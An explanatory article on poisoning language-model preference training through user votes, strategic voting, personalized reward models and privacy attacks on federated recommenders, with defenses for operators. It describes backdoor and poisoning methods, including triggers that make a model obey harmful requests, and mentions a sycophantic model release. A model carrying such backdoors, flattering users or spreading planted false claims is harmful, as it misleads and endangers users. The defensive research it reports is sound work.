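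The random choice matters because training has little effect on an answer the model already gives every time. In a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model toward it by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average push is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and about 25 times smaller when p is 0.99.

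Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 (10%) of them poisoned and the rest from a public set of ordinary feedback. One false claim was that an invented animal, the wag, lives in the African jungle. After training, they asked the model ordinary questions without the attacker's instructions, either giving it a true and a false answer to choose between or letting it answer freely.

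| Attacker's goal | False or insecure option chosen | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% before; 51% after the basic attack, 65% after the stronger one | Little effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% |

The insecure code turned off the check that confirms a program is connected to the right website. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed in any of these tests, so an operator who looked only at that score would have missed the attack.

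The 51% is close to the 50% that random guessing between two answers would give. The basic attack therefore removed the model's strong preference for the true answer, but only the stronger attack made it favor the false one.

### Where the attack was weak

Outside code, the attack mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are the kind people usually ask an assistant. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false content, and few attackers could supply half of a service's feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to attack because the model could already produce the insecure option and the attack only had to make it more likely, whereas the other attacks had to override what the model had learned.

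Limiting users to voting on the model's own answers also affected how often it repeated false claims. When the researchers inserted questions and false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false claim in 97% of choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers.

The attack had a much smaller effect under DPO than under KTO. The paper reports 11% for the choice test and 5% for open-ended answers, but does not make clear whether the 11% is the new rate or the increase. Either way, it is far below the 65% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. The DPO test still suggests that the problem may not be confined to KTO.

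*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the probability a model assigns to an answer and how often it generates that answer. With 10% of DPO pairs poisoned, a Pythia model and a Qwen model both learned to assign a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers, but the attack succeeded in only 30% of tests on the Pythia model and 7% on the Qwen model. A likely reason is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, so a false answer can gain on the true one and still be less likely than many other outputs.

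Nobody tested the *LLM Hypnosis* attack on a commercial service, which might filter votes, combine them with other rewards or give them little weight. A script simulated the attacker's conversations by pairing prompts with prepared answers and assigning the votes. A separate test checked whether models would give the false answer when asked to choose at random. Qwen did so 47% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, while Zephyr included it in 68% of its answers. The results support each step of the attack separately, but they do not show that a user voting through a service's interface could change a released model.

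### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

In the financial-news tests, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned feedback. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract them.

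Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and inserted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This kind of hidden, triggered behavior is called a backdoor. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create it, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

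Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many votes an attacker needs. Their attacker wrote the poisoned text in full, while Hillel and colleagues' attacker could only vote. A backdoor also affects only requests with the trigger, which the attacker can make so rare that no honest example contradicts it. False news has to reach people who ask ordinary questions, and other users may rate answers to those questions too.

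The difference also suggests a limit to the rule about counts. A hundred false votes on the stock market are about 1% of 10,100 votes, but they may be nearly all the votes on that subject. Adding feedback about recipes and homework lowers their share of all votes but not their share of votes on the stock market. Honest votes on the same question might well dilute the attack, but Hillel and colleagues didn't vary the number of honest votes. An operator should test this by repeating the experiment with 0, 100 and 1,000 honest votes on the attacker's question.

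*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. In its simplified setting, the bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset, and existing data that conflicts with the attacker's goal makes the attack harder. The paper also finds that when the attacker's goal is far from the original model, DPO tends to stay closer to that model than RLHF does. This fits Hillel and colleagues' weak DPO results, although they compared DPO with KTO instead of RLHF.

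### Preference models with shared parts

A single reward model gives Ana and Ben the same scores even if she likes detailed answers and he likes friendly ones. Personalized preference models learn a set of shared scoring functions from many users and a few weights for each person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, define person u's score for answer y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_uB R_B(x, y)

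where the B functions R are the same for everyone, and the weights w belong to person u, are never negative and add up to 1. It is matrix factorization again, with answers in place of books. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) use the same structure.

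A hostile user can affect others through the shared functions. Suppose there are two such functions, one that scores detail and one that scores warmth (real ones are learned and have no such labels). Answer 2 mentions a particular seller, and votes from fake accounts have made the detail function give answers like it an extra point.

| | Detail | Warmth | Ana's score, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Ben's score, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
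|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer 2, before the attack | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Answer 2, after the attack | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Before the attack, the system predicted a 60% chance that Ana would prefer answer 1. Now it predicts 40%, though her weights haven't changed. Her score for answer 2 rose by 0.8, while Ben's rose by only 0.3, so the attack most affects people who rely on the corrupted function.

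During training, LoRe averages the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone with 1,000 comparisons counts no more than someone with ten. This stops one busy account from dominating, but it also means a fake account with a single comparison counts as much as a real user with hundreds. As in LINEUP, people who join after training get only their own weights, so a fake account opened then can't affect anyone else until the operator retrains the shared functions.

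No published experiment appears to have shown an attack on other users' personalized preference models. The attacks described so far change one model that all users share. In the nearest case, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the fine-tuning data could poison it to make a model refuse chosen topics or groups of users. This harmed particular people through the shared model, without changing any personal weights.

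An operator can run the missing test by training the shared functions with and without simulated fake accounts, from several random starts, and counting how many genuine users' predicted choices switch to the attacker's answer. The operator should then refit everyone's weights and count again, because Ana's own votes might reduce her reliance on the corrupted function. That would give a personalized model some protection that a common model lacks.

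### When lying about a preference pays

Some people exaggerate their feedback because they have noticed that it helps make the model suit them, not because they want to spread false claims. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the underlying result from Siththaranjan and colleagues, that pooled comparisons implicitly rank answers by the Borda count. This voting rule gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it.

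Suppose five people rank brief, detailed and rambling answers, and each ranking gives two points to first place, one to second and none to last. Three people rank the styles in that order, and the other two put detailed first, brief second and rambling last. Brief wins with 8 points to 7 for detailed. If the two now pretend to prefer rambling answers to brief ones, brief drops to 6 points and their favorite, detailed, wins with 7. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that public rankings of language models based on such votes have the same weakness.

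In theory, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof rule for k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. This is because the rule must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and in the worst case everyone else dislikes the result.

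Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. If five people want detail to have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last person claims to want 50, the mean jumps to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable plausible values. It is only approximately strategyproof, so a rater may still gain by lying, but under certain assumptions that gain shrinks as each rater supplies more data. Fake accounts remain a problem, since two more claiming 50 would move the median to 4, and enough of them would move it to 50.

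Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied two rules that are exactly strategyproof in their model, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. The first settles each question by a vote that records only which side a person is on, so exaggeration has no effect. The second, random dictatorship, answers each question as one randomly chosen person would. Both ignore how strongly people feel. If a few people care a great deal about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare. On four sets of real choices, including ratings of language-model answers by 2,387 people, it lost only a limited fraction of that welfare because the data contained no such strong minorities.

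They also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if everyone votes with perfect consistency and the model later faces the same two-way choices as in training. Real votes are less consistent. Someone with a slight preference for brief answers might choose them 60% of the time, and could gain influence by choosing them every time. An assistant also selects from a huge number of possible answers, not two. In the example with three styles, the user lost nothing by lying because the model would never have given a rambling answer anyway.

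Payments are another solution. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, attach a cost to each report so that raters do best by telling the truth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives truthful workers more influence or pay over time. These schemes suit hired raters better than customers who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback for free. Park and colleagues also describe personalized models with shared parts, but their truthfulness rule applies only to the single combined model. People using a personalized model have some reason to be honest anyway, because false votes make their own weights worse, much as false ratings made readers' own predictions worse in GroupLens.

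None of these rules stops an attacker who wants the bad result. If someone wants the model to spread false news, their vote for it is honest. Under random dictatorship, 1,000 fake accounts among a million users would decide about 0.1% of all answers.

### Checks an operator can run

Each account's cap should be a fixed number of votes, not a percentage of the total. If a service collects a million votes, a limit of 0.1% lets one account cast 1,000, ten times the number of poisoned examples in the financial-news test. With a limit of five votes per training round, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100. Capping each account's votes on a single subject also helps, because ordinary users rarely rate dozens of answers to the same question. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, so these caps are only as effective as the limits on registration. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial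 Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about 1,000 votes could change the order in a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on protections that substantially raised the cost of an attack.

**Provenance** means recording the account, date, full prompt, answer and model version for every vote. The prompt is especially important because it lets an operator check whether a user who upvoted a false claim had supplied it. An operator could exclude votes on answers that mostly repeat the prompt, but this would also discard honest feedback on translation and proofreading. Reliability scores can help too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to filter and weight the votes of unvetted users. An attacker could still appear reliable by voting honestly on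 everything except the target.

Training methods that tolerate some false votes offer further protection, but they are at an early stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO for an attacker who can reverse a limited number of votes, and notes a lack of earlier defenses against attacks aimed at a particular behavior. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies limits on the damage from an attacker who adapts as the system learns, but tests reward learning only with a simple linear model.

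**Held-out probes** are questions that the operator never trains on and asks before and after each update. They are needed because general benchmarks can miss damage. In *SAFER* (2025), reversing a carefully chosen 0.5% to 5% of votes damaged a reward model's judgment of safety, but its scores on ordinary chat stayed about the same at some of these levels. Reversing random votes had little effect, so testing with random errors would not reveal the danger either.

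The operator can't know in advance which claim an attacker will choose, but can look for clues in the votes. The operator should write separate probes for subjects where a few accounts cast many votes, or where upvoted answers contradict the current model's. These probes should include both open and multiple-choice questions, since the two gave very different results in *LLM Hypnosis*. Each probe should also be repeated many times, because if a false claim appears in 5% of answers, 20 attempts will miss it more than a third of the time. When the answers to a probe change, the operator can retrain without the suspect votes to see whether they were the cause.

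Testing an update on a few users first may not reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o this way, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

**Rollback** requires a saved copy of the previous model and a quick way to switch to it. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Further training on clean data is a poor substitute, since it weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors only slowly and unevenly. Before training again, the operator must also remove the bad votes from the stored feedback, along with any later votes on answers in which the poisoned model repeated the false claim.

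## Federated training: what it hides and what still leaks

Most of the systems described so far collect everyone's data in one place. Federated learning keeps the raw data on each person's device, so the operator has no central table of purchases that a thief could copy. But each device still sends the operator model updates computed from its owner's data, and these updates can reveal much of that data.

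### One round of training

A federated recommender usually splits matrix factorization in two. Each user's embedding stays on that user's phone, and the server holds the item embeddings. One round of training has four steps:

1. The server picks a group of users and sends their phones the current item embeddings.
2. Each phone combines these with its own user embedding and trains on its owner's history.
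3. The phone keeps the new user embedding and sends back the changes to the item embeddings.
4. The server combines the changes from all the phones and uses the result in the next round.

In partial sharing, the server combines only some parts of the model, and the rest stay with each user. *Federating Recommendations Using Differentially Private Prototypes* (2020) explains that without this split, as in a direct application of the original federated method, the server would receive both user and item embeddings and could predict what each person likes.

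Suppose Ben's phone holds the embedding (1.0, 0.0) and takes one training step, using the rule and step size of 0.5 from the earlier example. The table shows what the phone sends back for four of the books.

| Book | Embedding from the server | Used in training as | Prediction for Ben | Change sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas* | (0.9, 0.2) | Bought (1) | 0.9 | (0.05, 0) |
| *Diabetes* | (0.4, 0.5) | Bought (1) | 0.4 | (0.30, 0) |
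| *Essays* | (0.5, 0.5) | Not bought (0) | 0.5 | (−0.25, 0) |
| *Fishing* | (0.2, 0.6) | Not used | 0.2 | (0, 0) |

If Ben's phone trained only on his purchases, every book with a nonzero change would be one he bought. Phones therefore also train on a random sample of books their owners haven't bought, such as *Essays* here. These examples make the purchases harder to pick out, and the model needs them to learn what people don't choose.

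But they don't hide the purchases well. Training raises Ben's predicted score for a book he bought and lowers it for a sampled one. The server can tell the two apart by taking the dot product of each book's change and the embedding it sent out for that book. For a book Ben didn't buy, the result is −0.5 times the square of his predicted score, which can never be positive. The results are 0.045 for *Atlas*, 0.12 for *Diabetes* and −0.125 for *Essays*, so the server can identify the first two as purchases without access to Ben's embedding.

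Sampling more books would not defeat this check. Sampling too many extra items also makes recommendations worse and overloads the network, while sampling too few exposes people's preferences, according to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The FedRec++ system uses "denoising" devices to cancel the errors that the extra items introduce, according to *Spattack* (2025).

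### Recovering purchases from a phone's update

Real systems take many training steps per round and often use neural networks, so the server can't read off purchases this easily. In *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could still infer them. Their attack, known as IMIA or IFed-MIA, assumes that the server follows the training protocol but tries to infer purchases from the updates it receives. The server knows the learning rate and that each phone samples four unbought items for every bought one. Every item whose embedding changed was in the training data, so the server must work out which of those items the user bought.

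1. Label the changed items at random as real or sampled, in roughly the right proportion.
2. Train an imitation of the user's model on these labels.
3. Compare the imitation's item embeddings with the ones the phone sent. Where they are closest, treat the label as correct and keep it.
4. Relabel the other items at random and repeat until enough real items have been found.

This works because an item's embedding tends to end up similar when its label is the same, even if the private user embedding started from different values.

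Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr (2023), in *RAIFLE*, replaced the random relabeling with optimization. Their server guesses both the user's interactions and the private user embedding, simulates the phone's training, and measures how far the simulated update is from the real one. It then adjusts both guesses to reduce the difference. Keeping the user embedding on the phone therefore doesn't prevent the attack, because the server can estimate it along with the interactions.

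The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the attacker's picks that are correct with the share of real items the attacker finds. A perfect attack scores 1. Fed-NCF is a federated version of neural collaborative filtering, and Fed-LightGCN also uses the links between users and items.

| Attack and recommender | MovieLens-100K | Steam games | Amazon phones and accessories |
|---|---|---|---|
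| Random guessing | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IMIA on Fed-LightGCN | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| IMIA on Fed-NCF | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| RAIFLE on Fed-NCF | 0.98 | 0.92 | Not tested |

Random guessing is a weak baseline here. If phones sample unbought items evenly from the whole catalog, a bestseller in the update is more likely to have been bought than an obscure item, so an attacker could beat 0.20 using popularity alone. Yuan and colleagues found that telling the attacker which items were popular improved IMIA in most cases. But popularity could hardly explain RAIFLE's near-perfect scores.

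RAIFLE's conditions also favored the attacker because Pham and colleagues gave every user a freshly randomized model and attacked its first update, whereas a phone in a running service often trains a model that has already learned a lot. *Twice the gradient twice the privacy risk in federated learning* found that reconstruction attacks on federated recommenders work best early in training and less well as the model settles. It also found that combining a user's gradients from several training steps made reconstruction more accurate, even when the steps were up to 230 apart. An operator should therefore test several updates from the same person, at different stages of training.

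All these attacks ran on public datasets. In the 2025 conference slides for *RAIFLE*, the researchers described federated recommenders as having no real-world deployment.

### Noise or smaller updates

A phone can add random noise to its changes before sending them to the server. Yuan and colleagues compared this defense with one that penalizes changes to the item embeddings during the phone's training. The penalty shifts more of the learning to the private user embedding, so less information reaches the server. In the table, accuracy is the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top ten recommendations from Fed-NCF.

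| Protection | MovieLens: IMIA's F1 | MovieLens: accuracy | Steam: IMIA's F1 | Steam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 36.9% | 0.671 | 66.5% |
| Light noise | 0.547 | 33.1% | 0.601 | 59.0% |
| Medium noise | 0.395 | 29.6% | 0.333 | 45.2% |
| Heavy noise | 0.252 | 17.0% | 0.220 | 22.2% |
| Penalty on changes | 0.215 | 35.3% | 0.206 | 59.6% |

The penalty looks much better than noise against IMIA, which it reduced to random guessing with little loss of model accuracy. RAIFLE still scored 0.382 on MovieLens and 0.316 on Steam against the same defense. The penalty makes the changes smaller but doesn't remove the information in them, so a better attack recovers more.

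Noise lowers accuracy less with some models. With Fed-LightGCN on Steam, medium noise cut IMIA's F1 from 0.601 to 0.339 and accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.9%. Noise also gives a formal privacy guarantee, which the penalty doesn't, but the guarantee can be too weak to help. At a noise level that Pham and colleagues call typical in practice, their attack still had an AUC of 0.74 on MovieLens and 0.90 on Steam.

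### Inferring gender and age

An update can also reveal traits, such as gender and age, that are not recorded in a person's purchases or ratings. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) assumes that the server knows the gender and age group of 10% of users, perhaps because they agreed to share them. The server trains a small neural network to predict these traits from those users' updates, then applies it to everyone else's. The F1 score was 0.677 for gender and 0.528 for age on MovieLens-100K, and 0.684 for gender and 0.522 for age on MovieLens-1M.

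These scores beat random guessing, the baseline Zhang and colleagues used. But MovieLens-1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, and 3,421 of its 6,040 users are under 35, so an attacker who ignored the updates and labeled everyone a man under 35 would also get a good score. How good depends on how the F1 score averages the classes.

| On MovieLens-1M | Gender | Age, in three groups |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | 0.68 | 0.52 |
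| Commonest class, if F1 is the share of users classified correctly | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Commonest class, if larger classes count for more | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Commonest class, if every class counts equally | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Zhang and colleagues also call their scores "accuracy". If that means the share of users classified correctly, the attack did worse than always guessing the same class would, but if every class counts equally, it did much better. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone how much the updates leak.

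The recommender's design suggests a more direct leak. It takes user features, including gender and age, as input, and the phone uploads the weights that process them. If gender is two inputs, one for men and one for women, a man's phone changes only the weights attached to the first. A server could then learn his gender by checking which weights had changed, without using a neural network. In the tests, these user-side weights leaked more information than the item embeddings or the later layers, which is a good reason to keep them on the phone.

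*User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (Hu and Song, 2024) provides better evidence that recommenders learn gender. It reports AUC, on which a fixed guess always scores 0.5, whatever the share of men. Even though the phones added noise to what they sent, a classifier that predicted gender from users' learned representations had an AUC of 0.817 for the federated recommender FedGNN and 0.755 for another, FedNCF.

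The results for age were less clear. The attacker placed 48.9% of MovieLens users in the correct one of seven age groups under FedGNN, but only 35.8% under FedNCF. About 35% of the users are between 25 and 34, so the attack on FedNCF was barely more accurate than guessing that age group for everyone.

### Letting users choose what to hide

Hu and Song's own system, UC-FedRec, lets each user decide which traits to protect. People who don't mind revealing their gender help train a shared classifier that predicts it from a user's representation. The phones of people who want to hide it adjust their representations until the same classifier assigns both answers equal probability.

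In the main test, each user hid each trait with 30% probability. The last column shows how often a user's held-out film ranked in the top ten against 50 other films.

| FedGNN on MovieLens | Gender AUC | Age accuracy | Held-out film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 0.817 | 48.9% | 84.3% |
| Training stopped early | 0.787 | 36.4% | 79.4% |
| UC-FedRec | 0.631 | 28.3% | 78.3% |

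With UC-FedRec, the classifier predicted age worse than a fixed guess would, but could still infer gender to some extent. A stronger setting lowered the gender AUC to 0.5 and brought the figure in the last column to 75%. Stopping the training early reduced accuracy nearly as much as UC-FedRec's normal setting did and protected gender much less.

The method depends on some users disclosing their traits so that the system can train its classifiers. When 30% of traits were private, the system could reduce the gender AUC to about 0.56 and still rank the held-out film in the top ten 75% of the time. When all traits were private, the system could not train the classifiers, and the same level of protection reduced the top-ten rate to 63%. The traits also overlap, so hiding gender removed a little of the information about age.

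The volunteers may also reveal their traits to the server while helping to train the classifier. Suppose Ben is a man, and the classifier gives him a 60% chance of being a man and a 40% chance of being a woman. The training signal for each answer is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The signal is therefore −0.4 for "man" and +0.4 for "woman", and the negative number marks the right answer. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this leak by adding randomness inside the classifier, so that a phone can train it on its owner's trait without sending such a clear signal. The paper reports better protection and better recommendations than earlier methods on three datasets.

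UC-FedRec can also protect people who change their minds after training. The server applies the classifier directly to their embeddings, without another round on their phones. However, this requires the server to have embeddings that a stricter design would keep on the phone.

### Secure aggregation

All the attacks above rely on seeing one person's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of many updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example, the true values are the changes to the first number in the embedding of *Diabetes*.

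| Phone | True change | Shared with Ben | Shared with Ana | Shared with Chloe | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.3 | | +5 | +2 | 7.3 |
| Ana | 0 | −5 | | +7 | 2.0 |
| Chloe | −0.1 | −2 | −7 | | −9.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | | | | 0.2 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is correct, but the value Ben's phone sends reveals nothing about his change. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can still finish the sum when a phone loses its connection.

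**Leakage from the sum.** Most phones train on only a small part of the catalog. If only Ben's phone trained on *Diabetes* in a round, the sum for that book is his change alone. Suppose a shop has 10,000 books and picks 100 phones, each training on 50 random books. For any given book that Ben's phone trained on, the chance that none of the other 99 phones did is 0.995⁹⁹, or 61%. The chance would be higher for books that few people buy.

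The server would not know from this sum that the change was Ben's. But in the simple model above, all the changes from his phone lie along the same line as his embedding, usually in one direction for books he bought and in the opposite direction for sampled books. The server might be able to group these changes into one person's basket and then identify him by the books he has reviewed.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes revealing a total only if enough phones contributed to it. To count the contributors, each phone tells the server which positions in its update are nonzero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk, but in a recommender those positions correspond to items. The server would get a list of every item that Ben's phone trained on, and only the sampled items in that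 list would obscure which ones he bought.

**Leakage across rounds.** *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) points out that the guarantee applies to a single round. Suppose Ben, Ana and Chloe take part in one round and only Ana and Chloe in the next, and the totals are 0.2 and −0.1. If Ana's and Chloe's changes stay the same, the difference, 0.3, is Ben's change. The estimate is less accurate the more their changes vary, but a server can average out some of the variation by comparing many rounds.

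**Leakage from the finished model.** Secure aggregation doesn't change the model that training produces, so anything the model memorized is still there. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for analyzing biomedical data across institutions, therefore treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complements. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from their sum or from the released model.

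*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test that a recommender's operator could adapt. The test runs a membership attack twice, once on what a curious server would see without secure aggregation and once on the merged model the server would see with it. The second result measures the leak that remains under secure aggregation, and the difference between the two results measures the protection it adds.

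The server usually decides who takes part, so a dishonest one can pick Ben and fill the rest of the group with fake participants that send zeros. The sum is then Ben's update. If participants are supposed to add noise to protect one another, the fake ones can leave it out.

The server can also single out Ben when the other participants are real people. Pham and colleagues showed this for federated search ranking, in which the server describes each search result as a list of numbers. The server sets certain numbers to zero for everyone except Ben, so only his phone changes the weights attached to them. In a simulation with up to 1,000 participants and no noise, the attack recovered Ben's clicks perfectly regardless of how many people took part. When everyone added noise, larger groups protected Ben better. At one noise level, the attack's AUC fell from 0.75 with ten participants to 0.54 with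 1,000.

Phones could check with each other that they all received the same model. Suimon and colleagues object that this fails when the server sends everyone the same altered model, and that it can't work in personalized systems, where phones are supposed to receive different models. The secure aggregation protocol they build on picks participants by public randomness instead of letting the server choose. That makes it harder for the server to surround Ben with fake participants, unless it has already registered many of them.

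### What participants and outside users can learn

Yuan, Pham and Zhang and their colleagues all put the attacker at the server, so their figures don't measure what other users can learn.

Each participant receives the item embeddings at the start of a round. If Ana's phone takes part in two consecutive rounds, she can compare the two versions and subtract her own contribution, which leaves the combined changes of everyone else. If Ben was the only other participant, she has his update and can use the same attacks as the server. With 99 others, she has only their total, but a rare book's embedding may still have changed because of one person. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because every participant needs the combined result to continue training.

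Ana can also calculate how similar any two books' embeddings are and track how that similarity changes from round to round. This resembles the attack on public related-items lists, but it uses exact numbers instead of rankings, and exact numbers gave the strongest results in Calandrino and colleagues' tests. A shop that hides its related-items lists from the public could therefore be giving every participating phone a more detailed version of them. Randomly sampling unbought books would add some noise, and a round with many participants would hide more.

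The auditor can test this by running the same sequence of rounds with and without Ben's purchase of *Diabetes*, giving the models from both runs to a simulated attacker who takes part in the training, and measuring how well the attacker can tell the two runs apart. The test should vary the number of people per round and how often the attacker takes part.

Federated training does little to change what recommendations reveal to an outside user, who sees nothing else. If Ben's phone sends the only update in a round, Ana's predicted preference for *Diabetes* rises exactly as much as it did when the shop held all the data. The earlier tests of recommendation lists and fake accounts therefore still apply.

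### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Mi and colleagues' survey lists four federated recommenders built on language models. In these systems, each device fine-tunes some of the model's own weights or a separate adapter, and the server combines the results. A server that has the base model and receives Ben's adapter separately could try the attack in *LoRA-Leak*, which compares the two to tell whether a text was in the training data. But here the adapter is trained only on Ben's text, so the server would know that any text it detected was his.

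Secure aggregation would hide Ben's adapter in the sum. The sum would probably reveal less than it would in a recommender with item embeddings, because each phone normally changes most of the adapter's weights and few weights are changed by only one phone. But Kandpal and colleagues found that people are easier to detect when they supply a larger share of the training data. In a round with ten participants, each may supply about a tenth of the data, far more than their share of the finished model's training data. An auditor should therefore run the membership tests on one participant's adapter, on the combined adapter after a single round, and on the final combined adapter.

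## Malicious participants in federated personalization

An attacker who joins federated training with fake accounts controls the devices those accounts run on. The server never sees the user history behind an update, so it can't check that any training took place, and the attacker can send any numbers that help the attack.

### Why an update is more powerful than a rating

A fake purchase affects other users only through the training rule. Suppose a fake account, whose filler has given it the embedding (0.5, 0.5), reports buying *Fishing*, whose embedding is (0.2, 0.6). The prediction is 0.4 and the error is 0.6, so with the earlier step size of 0.5, the phone sends a change of (0.15, 0.15). This raises Ana's predicted preference for *Fishing* from 0.32 to 0.50, still below her 0.6 for *Essays*. An attacker who writes the update by hand can send (0.4, 0), which raises her prediction to 0.72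 and puts *Fishing* above *Essays*. The attacker can also repeat that change in every round, whereas the change from an honest phone shrinks as the prediction approaches 1.

The attacker also receives the current item embeddings whenever the server picks one of the fake accounts, so the attacker doesn't need to train a substitute recommender. The attacker doesn't have other users' embeddings, which stay on those users' phones.

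Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecAttack*, compared handwritten updates with fake purchases in the same federated recommender, which used matrix factorization. The table gives the hit ratio for the top ten, in percent, with 5% of users hostile. (Papers on federated attacks call this the exposure ratio and use "hit ratio" for accuracy.)

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam games |
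|---|---|---|---|
| Fake purchases, random filler | 0 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Fake purchases, bandwagon filler | 0.2 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Fake purchases, only popular filler | 0.1 | 5.0 | 76.4 |
| FedRecAttack's updates | 94.8 | 97.0 | 98.5 |

On the film data, only the handwritten updates had a large effect. On Steam, where the average user has 31 games and most games have few players, fake purchases could do most of the damage that handwritten updates could.

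Rong and colleagues also compare their attack with two attacks that use optimized fake ratings, one by Li and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues. But their figures for those two attacks match the ones Huang and colleagues published for a neural recommender, so this second comparison is between attacks on different recommenders and is less informative.

### How the attacks choose their updates

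In *PipAttack*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe is the first systematic poisoning attack on federated recommenders. It exploits recommenders' tendency to favor popular items, whose embeddings form a recognizable cluster. The attacker finds out which items are popular, for example from public sales figures, and trains a small classifier to predict an item's popularity from its embedding. The attacker's fake accounts then send updates that move the target item's embedding until the classifier classifies it as popular. Two further terms in the attack's objective raise the target's score for the fake accounts and keep the updates close to what honest training on those accounts would produce. When 10% of users were malicious on MovieLens-1M, or 5% on Amazon phone products, the least popular item reached everyone's top five.

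FedRecAttack estimates the missing user embeddings from interactions that are public, such as likes and comments. The attacker fits an embedding for each user to these interactions while holding the shared item embeddings fixed, then calculates which changes to the item embeddings would lift the target item just above the last item on each user's recommendation list. Each fake account sends part of these changes, within limits on the number of items it changes and the size of each change.

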